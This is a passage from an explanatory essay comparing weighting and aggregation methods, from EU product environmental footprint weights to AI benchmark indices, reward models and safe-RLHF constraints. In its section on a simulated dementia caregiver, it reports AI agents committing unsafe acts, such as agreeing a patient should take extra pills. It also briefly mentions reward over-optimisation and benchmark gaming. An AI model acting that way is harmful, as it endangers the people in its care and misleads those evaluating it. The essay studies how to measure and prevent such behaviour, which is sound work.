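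This suggests that splitting a problem into parts increases its total weight, but doesn't prove it, because the groups also answered different questions. The survey formula supports the same conclusion. The public gave the three kinds of eutrophication an average of 60.6 points each. If the survey had contained one item with that score, and the other scores had stayed the same, its weight would have been 5.1%. Respondents might have scored a single, broader item higher, but even 100 points from everyone, the maximum, would have produced a weight of only 7.7%. To measure the effect properly, researchers would need to give the split and unsplit lists to two random halves of the same sample.

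Grouping the impacts by area did limit the effect. The natural environment had a fixed 32% of the public's weight, so extra eutrophication items took weight from other environmental impacts and not from health or resources. Equal weighting has no such limit. With 16 equally weighted categories, the three for eutrophication get 18.75% in total and climate change gets 6.25%. An AI evaluator who averages three coding tests and one mathematics test likewise gives coding three quarters of the weight. Setting a weight for each subject and then dividing it among that subject's tests avoids this.

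### Importance is not an exchange rate

The points in the EU surveys are importance weights. A weighted sum needs trade-off weights, because it lets an improvement in one impact pay for a deterioration in another. Suppose one unit of impact $i$ does an amount of harm $d_i$, and the analyst divides results by the world's yearly total $R_i$. The score then ranks products by total harm only if

$$w_i \propto d_i\, R_i$$

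The correct weight for an impact category is proportional to the harm that the whole world's impact in that category does in a year. Someone who scores "radiation" against "tiny particles" without being told the amount of either is unlikely to be estimating that harm.

Panels can produce misleading weights. Suppose fine particles cause the loss of a million healthy years of life worldwide each year, and routine radioactive emissions cause the loss of a thousand. If a panel finds both equally worrying, each still gets a weight of one half.

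| Product | Particles (millionths of world total) | Radiation (millionths of world total) | Score | Healthy years of life lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 2 | 1.50 | 1.002 |
| B | 1.5 | 1 | **1.25** | 1.501 |

B gets the better score but does about 50% more harm. The panel members may have been sincere about their worries, but it was a mistake to use their answers as exchange rates.

Sala and colleagues acknowledged that respondents allocate points without regard to the scale of each impact, and they gave their own procedure the lowest mark for using weights consistently. They also considered outranking, which can use importance weights properly, but it required performance classes for every type of product, and these did not exist. Another option was to have people weigh only the three areas of protection, but this depended on damage models that the JRC did not trust. The procedure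 they chose was feasible with the information available.

They also criticised Ponsioen and Goedkoop's damage-model weights for depending more on the size of current emissions than on the severity of the impact. This is less convincing because, as the formula shows, a weight applied after normalisation should depend on both. Radiation gets only 0.27% in that set because routine releases do little total damage, however frightening radiation may be. A better objection is that the damage estimates are uncertain.

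A different question could produce trade-off weights. If preventing a year of the world's particle pollution is worth 100 points, how many points is preventing a year of its routine radioactive releases worth? Few people could answer without information about the damage, but respondents would at least know what they were comparing.

### Critics of the EU weights

Goedkoop, who had argued for endpoints at Brighton, objected to the JRC's plan in 2017, partly because people find it too hard to weigh more than three to five things at once. The Eco-indicator 99 panel had weighed only three kinds of damage, which models had already estimated. Goedkoop wrote, "Uncertain science is always better than no science at all," and complained that the JRC was asking panels to do the models' work.

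Matthias Finkbeiner, another LCA specialist, doubted that endpoints make the task much easier. He wrote that people have a rough idea of what human health means, but no idea what they are weighing when the unit is a healthy life year lost or an added cost of extracting resources. He also wrote that normalisation references usually affect the result far more than weights do, as they did for the solar technologies. He proposed keeping weighting out of the assessment method and leaving it to policymakers.

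In June 2018 Maartje Sevenster criticised the finished weights in *PEF weighed and found wanting*, a guest post on the blog of Weidema's consultancy. Sevenster (2018) argued that the specialists' procedure threw away scientific knowledge. An impact scores 1 for duration if it lasts less than a month and 100 if it lasts more than a century, so radioactive pollution that lasts for hundreds of thousands of years counts only a hundred times as much as something that is over within weeks. Sevenster added that the criteria overlap and that averaging scores from such arbitrary levels has no mathematical meaning. The JRC had already answered the point about overlap by saying that each criterion covers something distinct, since a long-lasting impact may still be reversible.

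Sevenster would prefer weights based on the cost of damage, as in Weidema's rival method, Stepwise. In *Valuation for Product Environmental Footprint*, a 2016 paper for a Nordic project, Weidema explains this approach by defining a weight as a marginal value, meaning how much of one thing people would give up for a little more of another. He thinks much criticism of money values confuses this with a moral value, such as the worth of human life in itself. The distinction answers the charge that pricing a small health risk means putting a price on a person, but it does not show that any particular price is right. Stepwise values a healthy life year at 74,000 euros, based on how much a person could produce in a year, and someone could reasonably reject that basis.

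Sala and colleagues told critics of weighting in general that no science can identify the right weights. They argued that weights can only be a convention, which people should judge by whether the procedure is robust, consistent and inclusive. Weidema and Sala agree on part of this. Both co-authored a paper with Pizzol and others that called the international standard's objection to weighting "rather one-sided", because LCA involves value choices throughout.

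The JRC's reply answers the objection that the weights are subjective, because a convention can settle whose values count. It doesn't answer the complaints about importance weights and arbitrary scales. Those complaints are about consistency, which is one of the JRC's own tests, and a convention can't turn importance weights into exchange rates.

### Asking people to choose

GLAM is a United Nations project that is developing a global LCA method. Its members wanted weights for three areas: human health, ecosystem quality, and natural resources and ecosystem services (benefits people get from nature, such as clean water). They used software to compare the available methods and narrow the list to ten, then chose a choice experiment, partly because more members were available to run one than any other method.

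*Weighting factors for LCA* (Subaşı, Askham and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of more than 3,000 people in countries at all income levels. Respondents chose between scenarios with different amounts of damage instead of assigning points. For instance, one scenario might have less illness and another fewer species at risk of extinction. The researchers set the amounts starting from estimates of current damage, including 12% of land species at risk. The choices show how much of one kind of damage people will accept to avoid another.

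The researchers calculated the weights in two ways. The first was a multinomial logit model, a standard statistical model of choice. With two scenarios, the probability that a person chooses A is

$$P(A) = \frac{e^{V_A}}{e^{V_A} + e^{V_B}}, \qquad V = \sum_i \beta_i x_i$$

where $x_i$ is the level of damage in area $i$, and $\beta_i$ shows how strongly it affects people's choices. The researchers estimated the values of $\beta_i$ that best fit the answers and converted them into weights that add up to 1. For the other method, they worked person by person and used linear programming, an optimisation technique, to find the weights that best reproduced each individual's choices.

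| Area | Logit model | Person by person |
|---|---|---|
| Human health | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Ecosystem quality | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Natural resources and ecosystem services | 0.26 | 0.27 |

The close match shows that the choice of calculation made little difference to the overall weights. It is weaker evidence that the survey itself was sound, because both methods used the same answers, and poorly described scenarios would have distorted both sets of weights.

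The global weights also average over income groups with different priorities. Respondents in high-income countries gave ecosystem quality the highest weight, while those in the two lower-income groups prioritized human health. In upper-middle-income countries, the two areas tied under the logit model, and health came first under the other method. A company that uses the global weights for a product sold only in high-income countries may therefore be applying priorities its customers don't share, although the people harmed by making the product may live elsewhere.

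The EU's public survey gives similar shares for its three areas, at 0.39, 0.32 and 0.29. The similarity is only weak confirmation, because the areas are defined slightly differently and shares tend to be near a third each when people score three things relative to 100. The EU respondents also put health first, unlike the high-income group in the global survey.

In 2025 the GLAM group published a review of 27 weighting methods, none of which fully met all the group's criteria. The group classed all the monetary methods as producing trade-off weights and all the distance-to-target methods as producing importance weights. Methods based on stated judgements can produce either kind, depending on what people are asked.

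## Where do the weights in AI indices and reward models come from?

The EU's environmental weights came from surveys of thousands of people and a long debate among specialists. In AI, a company may choose the weights itself, a panel may supply them, or a statistical model may estimate them from benchmark results or from people's choices between answers. What a weight means and who can object to it depend on how it was set.

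### An index whose publisher sets the weights

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes an Intelligence Index that combines nine benchmarks. In version 5, which Artificial Analysis (2026) released in October, four categories each count for a quarter of the total. Six different models came first on at least one benchmark:

| Category | Benchmark | What it tests | Weight | Leader at release |
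|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Long office projects | 15% | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across business apps | 5% | Gemini 4 Argon |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Questions about long documents | 5% | Muse Wonder Full |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Code changes a maintainer would accept | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks at a command line | 10% | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
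| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Research tasks at a command line | 15% | GPT-6 Astra |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics | 10% | GPT-6 Astra |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Factual recall (10%) and avoiding false answers (5%) | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| General | HLE-Diamond | Difficult academic questions | 10% | Claude Opus 5.5 |

The total is a weighted average. Sebastian Raschka gives the example of Mistral Large 4, which scores 40.6 on knowledge work, 18.9 on coding, 13.0 on science and 31.7 on general questions. The unweighted mean of these four scores is 26.05, and the official total is 26.0.

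AA-Briefcase results are Elo ratings, which, as in chess, come from comparing competitors in pairs. To put them on the same scale as the percentages, the company calculates

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{Elo} - 500}{2000}$$

and cuts off anything below 0 or above 1. A lead of 100 Elo points is therefore worth 0.75 index points, the same as a lead of 5 percentage points on FrontierCode or 15 on GDP.pdf. If the company had divided by 1,000 instead, the Elo lead would be worth twice as much, with the nominal weight still at 15%.

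The company describes the index as a measure of capability on tasks that reflect real use. But it gives more weight to benchmarks with private questions or answers, which developers find harder to game. Such benchmarks had 20% of the weight in June, 40% in early September and 60% in October. So a benchmark's weight depends partly on how important the company thinks it is and partly on how much the company trusts it, much like the EU weights after their adjustment for data reliability. The methodology gives no survey or formula to explain why one benchmark gets 15% and another 5%.

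Artificial Analysis has a clearer basis for the weights in its indices for single professions, where it weights each capability by how often it appears in the field's real tasks. Its finance and accounting index gives 30% to multi-step office work and 25% to business knowledge. Critics can at least check how often a capability appears, although a rare task may matter more than a common one.

### What happened when the weights changed

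On 3 September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave OpenAI's new model 61 points, the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The next day, Artificial Analysis released version 4.2 of its index, in which Astra scored 4 points higher than Sol.

Version 4.2 added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf, dropped a science test that had become too easy, and changed the other weights. Astra led Sol by about 85 Elo points on AA-Briefcase and by 5 percentage points on GDP.pdf. With the current Elo conversion, these results add about 0.6 and 0.5 points to Astra's lead on the index. Most of the remaining 3 points must come from the older benchmarks, through their new weights, corrected marking or the removal of the science test, though rounding may explain some of them.

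Version 5 had a larger effect on open models, which their developers release for anyone to download. The best of them had been 3 points behind the leader, and in version 5 the gap was 12. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was still awaiting release, scored 46, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58. Four benchmarks explain nearly all of the difference:

| Benchmark | Weight | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Share of the gap |
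|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 59% | 34% | 3.8 points |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | 68% | 37% | 3.1 points |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 46% | 28% at most | 2.7 points at least |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | 61% | 45% | 1.6 points |

All four were new or revised in version 5, and they may well be better tests than the ones they replaced. Much of what changed in October was the test, but a reader who saw only the totals could easily have thought that open models had lost ground. The move to private questions can't explain the whole gap, because the two largest contributions to it come from public benchmarks.

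An index's effective weights can change even when its stated weights don't. The physics benchmark, CritPt v2, has 70 questions, and the company removed the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. The benchmark's weight stayed at 10%, so each remaining question now counts 75% more. If two models both solve those 30 questions and differ by 16 percentage points on the other 40, they would differ by only 9 points on the full set.

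Changes in grading seem to matter less. In August, Artificial Analysis replaced the models that grade several benchmarks and updated one set of tasks. Most models' scores changed by less than a point, although one gained 2.7 points.

Fixed category weights limit the influence of extra coding tests, but one skill can still count in two categories. Both Terminal-Bench tests, one under coding and the other under science, require a model to work at a command line, so command-line skill affects a quarter of the total.

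### Points from physicians

OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025) gets its weights from doctors. The benchmark has 5,000 health conversations, and the 262 physicians who worked on it wrote criteria for judging a model's reply to each one. A criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for things a reply should not do. The score for one reply is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{points for all criteria the reply meets}}{\text{sum of the positive points available}}$$

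To score replies to a user with chest pain, a physician might give 10 points for advising an emergency call, 4 for asking about breathing and 2 for plain language, and subtract 8 for recommending an unsafe dose of medicine. A reply that only advises the call in plain language scores 12 of the 16 possible points, or 75%. If it also recommends the unsafe dose, it scores 4, or 25%.

These points work as trade-off weights because they set how much good advice makes up for a dangerous mistake. They do so only within one conversation, since ten points are worth 62.5 percentage points here but only 25 in a conversation with 40 positive points available. Each conversation counts equally in the average, whether it concerns a heart attack or a mild rash. A physician who adds many minor criteria also reduces the weight of the serious ones, and two criteria that reward nearly the same advice give that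 advice extra weight.

A language model does the marking, and OpenAI checked it against physicians' judgments of whether replies met the criteria. That check doesn't show whether another physician would have given the emergency call 10 points or 5. When Artificial Analysis runs the benchmark, it also adjusts scores for length. This is sensible, since a longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion, but it is a weighting decision that the physicians did not make.

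### Grades from a panel of seven

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies instead of models. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine AI companies and 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance. Seven experts on AI and its governance then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best. The institute converts the letters to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, and averages twice:

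$$\text{overall} = \frac{1}{6} \sum_d \frac{1}{n_d} \sum_r g_{r,d}$$

Here $g_{r,d}$ is reviewer $r$'s grade in domain $d$, and $n_d$ is the number of reviewers who graded that domain. Every domain gets a sixth of the weight, whether it has four indicators, like existential safety, or ten, like information sharing.

The indicators within a domain have no fixed weights. The institute gave reviewers grading scales with absolute standards and let them emphasise whatever they considered most critical. For example, three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing. A reviewer who weighted all four equally would give whistleblowing an eighth of the whole index, while one who treated the three as a single topic might give it much less. The institute acknowledges a tension between this freedom and consistency across the panel.

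Readers cannot tell how much the reviewers agreed, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. A C could mean that everyone chose C, or that some chose A and others F. This matters most near a boundary. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, with an average of 2.28, when a C+ is worth 2.3. If all seven reviewers graded a domain, one reviewer raising that grade from C to C+ would lift the overall average by 0.007, so about three such changes would have kept the C+.

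The order of the top companies is much less sensitive to the weights. Anthropic's letter grade is at least as high as OpenAI's in all six domains, and OpenAI's is at least as high as Google DeepMind's, so almost any set of domain weights would leave the three in the same order. Lower down, Z.ai is ahead of Alibaba Cloud by 0.88 to 0.87, and a small change in the weights could reverse them.

The choice of domains has more effect on the grades. The institute includes existential safety, meaning preparation for extreme risks from future systems, although leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address it. Without this domain, Anthropic's average would rise from 2.66 to about 2.9, which would turn its C+ into a B−, and the top three would keep their order.

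### Influence from the pattern of scores

The research group Epoch AI infers each benchmark's influence on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the results of many models, instead of using a list of weights. Epoch AI's *Overview* counts 41 benchmarks, and a model doesn't need results on all of them. If models A and B were tested on one benchmark, and B and C on another, B's results connect the two benchmarks, so A can be compared with C.

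The approach, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out, resembles a method for comparing students who sat different exams. Epoch AI compares a model's capability to a chess player's Elo rating. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\mu_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Two benchmarks with the same difficulty of 145.4 show the effect:

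| | WeirdML, slope 0.08 | ARC-AGI, slope 0.21 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at a capability of 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at a capability of 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Capability points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

Real scores depart from these expectations, so Epoch AI also estimates how noisy each benchmark is. It assumes that the standard deviation around the expected score is

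$$2\sigma_b \sqrt{\mu_{m,b}(1-\mu_{m,b})}$$

which equals $\sigma_b$ at an expected score of 50% and shrinks towards 0% and 100%. A computer program then estimates all the capabilities, difficulties, slopes and noise levels together, looking for values that make the observed scores likely. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. Finally, it stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

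The formulas imply a weight for each benchmark. When capability rises slightly, the expected score changes by $\alpha_b\,\mu(1-\mu)$ per point. Squaring that and dividing by the variance of the noise gives roughly how much information the benchmark provides about a model's capability:

$$I_b \approx \frac{\alpha_b^2 \, \mu(1-\mu)}{4\sigma_b^2}$$

According to a comment on *A benchmark is a sensor*, a graph of this quantity is called an item information curve in educational testing. If ARC-AGI and WeirdML were equally noisy, ARC-AGI would have about seven times as much influence as WeirdML on the score of a model with a capability of 145.4. For a model at 166, which should score about 99% on ARC-AGI and 84% on WeirdML, ARC-AGI would have two thirds as much influence as WeirdML. A benchmark's weight therefore depends on which model Epoch AI is scoring.

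None of these quantities measures importance. Suppose Epoch AI added an honesty test to a collection of mostly mathematics and coding tests. If honesty scores did not rise with the others, the program would treat the test as noisy or give it a shallow slope, and the test would barely affect the index. A trivial word puzzle could affect the index a lot if stronger models reliably did better on it. The method also requires every slope to be positive, so it cannot represent a test on which more capable models tend to do worse.

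Similar benchmarks can gain extra influence too. The statistical model treats their errors as independent, so adding an exact copy of a test would make it seem to provide twice as much information. Several related coding tests could also pull the whole scale towards coding, since the model estimates "capability" from whatever scores it receives. The ECI has no category limits like those in the Intelligence Index. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that highly specialised models may get a low ECI even if they are very capable in their own field.

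Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives separate scores that make this visible. The table sets them beside the Intelligence Index as it stood on 3 September:

| Model | Intelligence Index | ECI | ECI, software only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | **66** | 164 | **167** |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61 | **166** | 164 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 162 | – |

Astra leads on the general ECI and has a record score of 170 on mathematics. The two indices use different benchmarks and weight them differently, so the weights may not be why their leaders differ. But Lee's figures show that a single capability number can hide how models' rankings reverse between fields.

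### Weights learned from people's choices

A reward model can learn its weights from examples of which answer people preferred. ArmoRM, which Wang, Xiong and colleagues described in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), is an early example. It first predicts 19 attributes of an answer, such as correctness, safety and length. A second network reads the user's request and decides how to mix them. In simplified form,

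$$R(x,y) = \sum_k g_k(x)\, a_k(x,y), \qquad P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}}$$

where $a_k$ is the predicted value of attribute $k$ for answer $y$ to request $x$, and $g_k$ is its weight for that request. $P$ is the chance that a person prefers the first answer. During training, the network adjusts the weights until these probabilities match people's choices as closely as possible. The weights vary with the request, so safety can count for more in a question about explosives than in one about poetry.

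This is close to the choice experiment behind the United Nations weights for LCA, and it also produces trade-off weights. Suppose people choose the more correct answer 88% of the time when two answers differ only by one unit of correctness, and the longer answer 73% of the time when they differ only by one unit of length. The formula then gives correctness a weight of 2 and length a weight of 1. An answer that is one unit less correct but two units longer therefore gets the same reward, although nobody chose that trade-off.

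ArmoRM's designers adjusted the other attributes to remove their correlation with length before mixing them, rather than accept everything the preference data implied about length. This was a judgement about which human preferences to respect, and a critic could reasonably ask why they chose to correct for length.

Splitting an attribute in two does not necessarily double its influence here. If "helpful" and "useful" always had the same value, the predictions would depend only on the sum of their weights. The choices would determine that sum but not how it is divided between the two attributes. Weights of 1.9 and 0.1 would fit as well as 1 and 1, but would give a very different reward to a later answer that was helpful but not useful. Training on the reward may produce such answers even if the original data contained none.

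The people who made the choices may also disagree, as respondents in richer and poorer countries did in the United Nations survey. A reward model trained on pooled choices would learn a compromise between the groups, and no one could tell from its weights that the groups existed.

### What an outsider can check

Sala and colleagues published their survey questions, the number of respondents, the average points from each group, the rule for merging the groups and many of the objections. A critic can use these to recalculate the weights under a different rule.

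Artificial Analysis publishes its weights, most of its test procedures and a history of every version. It also reports results by benchmark, so a reader who disagrees with the weights can calculate a total using different ones. However, readers cannot rerun the private tests, and Artificial Analysis gives little reasoning for the individual weights.

The AI Safety Index is nearly the reverse. The institute names its reviewers and publishes the evidence they saw and the companies' survey answers, so readers can form their own opinion of each company. But the reviewers' weights within each domain are unrecorded. An anonymous table of grades would at least show how much the reviewers disagreed, though readers might be able to work out who gave which grade, since there are only seven named reviewers and each was assigned to particular domains.

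Epoch AI gives the equations and statistical assumptions behind the ECI. A critic with the benchmark results can remove some tests, refit the model and see which companies gain. This is a better way to challenge the index than arguing about weights, because most of the human judgement goes into choosing the tests.

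## Should strength on one metric make up for weakness on another?

Weights set how much each metric counts, but the designer must also choose a rule for combining the metrics. The usual weighted sum allows full compensation, so an AI system can make up for poor safety by being more capable. Other rules limit or forbid this.

### From full compensation to none

Three hypothetical AI systems have scores out of 100 for capability, $c$, and safety, $s$. A is capable but unsafe, with $c = 98$ and $s = 40$. B is moderate on both, with $c = 70$ and $s = 66$. C is very safe but not very capable, with $c = 30$ and $s = 99$. The weights $w_c$ and $w_s$ are one half each.

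| Rule | Formula | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | $w_c c + w_s s$ | **69.0** | 68.0 | 64.5 |
| Geometric mean | $c^{w_c} s^{w_s}$ | 62.6 | **68.0** | 54.5 |
| Minimum | $\min(c, s)$ | 40 | **66** | 30 |
| Threshold | $c$, but only if $s \ge 60$ | rejected | **70** | 30 |
| Strict priority | compare $s$; use $c$ only to break ties | third | second | **first** |

With the weighted sum, A's 28-point lead over B in capability outweighs its 26-point deficit in safety. One point of capability makes up for one point of safety everywhere on the scale, so a system with 100 on capability and 0 on safety would score 50 and beat a system with 49 on both.

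The geometric mean makes a point worth more on the metric where a system is weaker. For A, a point of safety is worth 98/40, or about 2.5 points of capability. Strength on one metric can still make up for weakness on the other, though. If A's safety rose to 50, its capability would be enough for it to beat B again.

Scoring by the minimum allows no compensation, so B gets no credit for any further gain in capability. It also needs a common scale as much as a sum does, because somebody has to decide that 66 for safety is worse than 70 for capability.

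A safety threshold of 60 rejects A and ranks the others by capability alone, so a system with 71 for capability and 60 for safety would rank above one with 70 and 99. A veto works the same way but rejects systems for a yes-or-no failure, such as recommending a fatal dose of medicine. Strict priority for safety is the most extreme rule. It ranks C first, but it would rank a system that refused every request above C if that system scored 99.1 for safety.

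### Weak and strong sustainability

LCA researchers debate this question in terms of weak sustainability, where less of one kind of damage can make up for more of another, and strong sustainability, where it cannot. In *Implementation of stochastic multi attribute analysis (SMAA) in comparative environmental assessments*, Prado and Heijungs (2018) link the weighted sum to the weak view, because a product can offset poor results on some impacts without limit by improving on another. They place outranking closer to the strong view.

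Sala and colleagues write that no scientific basis exists for letting a decrease in one impact offset an increase in another. That is true, but there is no scientific basis for forbidding it either, and a buyer choosing between a shirt with lower emissions and one that used less water has to accept more of one impact to get less of the other. The case against offsetting is most persuasive for total impacts, since cleaner rivers would not replace a destroyed ozone layer. It is less persuasive for a single T-shirt, which cannot destroy the ozone layer on its own.

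Limits for single products are also hard to set. As Prado and Heijungs point out, nobody knows how much ozone depletion a load of laundry should be allowed to cause. AI evaluators can sometimes set limits more easily, since they can name particular answers that no amount of helpfulness would excuse.

### Outranking, step by step

Prado and Heijungs use a version of PROMETHEE, a family of outranking methods. For each pair of products, the one that does better on an impact earns a preference score that depends on its lead, $d$:

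$$\theta = \begin{cases} 0 & d \le q \\ \dfrac{d-q}{p-q} & q < d < p \\ 1 & d \ge p \end{cases}$$

The thresholds are the ones from the solar study: $p$ is the average standard deviation of the results on that impact, and $q$ is half of $p$. The product's net flow is the preference it earns minus the preference its rivals earn against it. In this invented example, lower impacts are better:

| Impact | A | B | $q$ | $p$ | Lead | $\theta$ | Net flow of A | Net flow of B |
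|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | 100 | 70 | 5 | 10 | B by 30 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Water | 20 | 28 | 5 | 10 | A by 8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.6 |

Finally, the analyst multiplies each net flow by its importance weight and adds the results. With equal weights, A gets −0.2 and B gets 0.2, so B ranks first. A would rank first only if water had more than 62.5% of the weight.

B's lead on climate would still count as 1 if it were 300 instead of 30. A cap like this can be dangerous when the options are AI systems. If an evaluator gave capability slightly more weight than safety, outranking would put a clearly more capable system ahead of a clearly safer one, however dangerous the more capable one was, because limiting compensation does not guarantee a minimum standard on any metric.

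As with internal references, the ranking can change when the analyst adds a product. Suppose the thresholds stay the same and the analyst adds C, which has 120 for climate and 30 for water and so is worse than A and B on both impacts. C loses clearly to both on climate, but on water it loses clearly to A and ties with B. That raises A's total to 0.8 and B's to only 0.7, so A now ranks first. Prado and Heijungs acknowledge the problem and advise analysts to remove options that are worse on everything. This would prevent the reversal here, but others can occur among options that each have some strength.

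The EU team considered an outranking method that would have sorted each product into one of five classes, from A to E, on every impact. Software would have repeated the sorting 10,000 times to allow for uncertainty, and the method could have included vetoes. Sala and colleagues rated it good at avoiding compensation but poor on stability, because the class boundaries could vary. They chose a weighted average instead, partly for feasibility, but conceded that some of its features were less desirable than those of outranking.

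The classes alone would not have stopped good results from making up for a bad one. With equal weights, a product in class A on 15 impacts and class E on the sixteenth would have counted as 94% class A, and catching the class E result would have required a veto.

### Compromises that a weighted sum cannot reach

Weighted sums also have a mathematical limitation. Suppose system D has 100 for capability and 20 for safety, E has 20 and 100, and F has 55 on both. F is an efficient compromise, meaning that no rival matches it on both metrics and beats it on one. Yet no set of weights puts it first:

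| Weight on capability | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36 | **84** | 55 |
| 50% | **60** | **60** | 55 |
| 80% | **84** | 36 | 55 |

On a graph of capability against safety, the straight line from D to E passes through the point (60, 60), and F lies below it. A weighted sum can find only the efficient options on the outer boundary formed by such lines, as *Divide and Learn* (2026) explains. A Chebyshev rule can find the others. It compares each system with an ideal point $z$ and scores it by its largest weighted shortfall, so lower is better:

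$$\max_i \; w_i\,(z_i - x_i)$$

If the ideal is 100 on both metrics and the weights are equal, D and E each score 40 and F scores 22.5. The lowest score is best, so F ranks first. If most of the weight were on safety, E would rank first instead.

The advantage is smaller in practice. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) tested both rules in small simulated environments, with 11 weight settings in one of them. The weighted sum struggled to find compromises like F, while the Chebyshev rule found several but missed others. In *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a smoothed Chebyshev rule worked best on problems with many such compromises, but the researchers didn't know the ideal point in advance and had to estimate it during training. Sometimes there is little to gain because one version is best on both objectives. *Harmony Harness* (2026), which improves the software around AI agents, reports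 this result on one benchmark.

A developer could also answer half of all requests with D and half with E. This would average 60 on both metrics, which is better than F, but an unsafe system would answer half the requests. Safety training raises the same question of whether a good average is enough.

### Training with a limit on harm

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained a chatbot to be as helpful as possible within a limit on harm. Crowdworkers judged the helpfulness and harmfulness of answers separately because the two often conflict. For example, refusing to answer is safe but may not help. One model learned to predict helpfulness, $R$, and another to predict harm, $C$, where a harm score of zero marks the boundary between safe and unsafe.

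The researchers wanted every answer to have a $C$ of zero or less. Since this is hard to guarantee, they limited the average instead. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes the problem as

$$\max \; \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] \le d$$

where $d$ is the limit. The algorithm turns this into a single objective, $\mathbb{E}[R - \lambda(C - d)]$, and raises the multiplier $\lambda$ when average harm is above the limit and lowers it when harm is below. At any moment the model is therefore still training on a weighted sum, but the designer sets the limit and the algorithm finds the weight. In human evaluations, three rounds of this training made a 7-billion-parameter model both more helpful and less harmful.

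Limiting the average harm score allows compensation again, this time between answers. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation". If one answer has a harm score of −10 and another has 5, the average is −2.5 and the model passes, although the second answer is unsafe. The paper replaces the harm score $C$ with $\max(C, 0)$, which gives very safe answers no extra credit. The two scores become 0 and 5, so the model fails.

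Peng and colleagues tested this on a model that already met the average limit even though nearly half its answers were unsafe. Further training with the average limit did not make it safer, but training with their version reduced the number of unsafe answers.

Other researchers have changed the limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes one method that requires the limit to hold with high confidence and another that constrains the whole distribution of harm. Its own method applies the trade-off while the model writes an answer, leaving the model itself unchanged. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) sets out a more general form, with one main objective and a minimum score for each of the others.

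A limit can also keep a reward from being pushed too high. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a 2023 method by Moskovitz and colleagues that raises a reward only until higher values stop meaning better answers. Finding that point requires a trial run and a more trustworthy judge of the answers.

### A caregiver that cannot earn back a violation

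In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained an AI agent to talk with simulated dementia patients. A judge model scored each conversation for progress on a care task, respect for the patient and the patient's state at the end. Another judgement recorded whether the agent had done anything unsafe, such as agreeing that a patient who had already taken their pills should take more.

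GDPO, one of the comparison methods, used safety as one of five rewards. Song and colleagues warn that an unsafe conversation with 8 points for the care task could get a higher advantage than a safe one with 5. The care-task lead probably wouldn't be enough without higher scores on other rewards. If the care-task score has a standard deviation of 2, as in an example from the paper, a 3-point lead becomes 1.5 after normalisation, while a safety violation subtracts at least 2. A modest lead on the patient's final state could make up the difference.

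Their own method uses a veto:

$$A = \begin{cases} A_{\text{performance}} & \text{if the conversation is safe} \\ -16 & \text{if it contains a violation} \end{cases}$$

The performance part always lies between −5 and 5, so an unsafe conversation ranks below every safe one. The researchers also replaced standard normalisation with ranks and added rewards for calming the patient at each turn. They measured the effect of the veto with and without these other changes:

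| Training | Caregiving quality | Conversations with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| GDPO | 0.74 | 7.6% |
| GDPO with veto | 0.72 | 2.8% |
| Ranks and turn rewards | 0.82 | 6.8% |
| Ranks, turn rewards and veto | 0.82 | 2.1% |

The veto greatly reduced violations in both cases. It slightly lowered quality when added to GDPO alone, but not when the agent also had better feedback about its care. The patients were simulated and an AI model graded the agent, so the effect on real patients could differ. A veto on the reward cannot rule out unsafe behaviour, since even in the simulation the final agent committed a violation in about one conversation in 48.

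### Gates and vetoes for image models

In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) normalised three rewards separately and added them with equal weights. One predicted which images people would prefer, one checked whether they included everything the user had requested, and one penalised unwanted additions.

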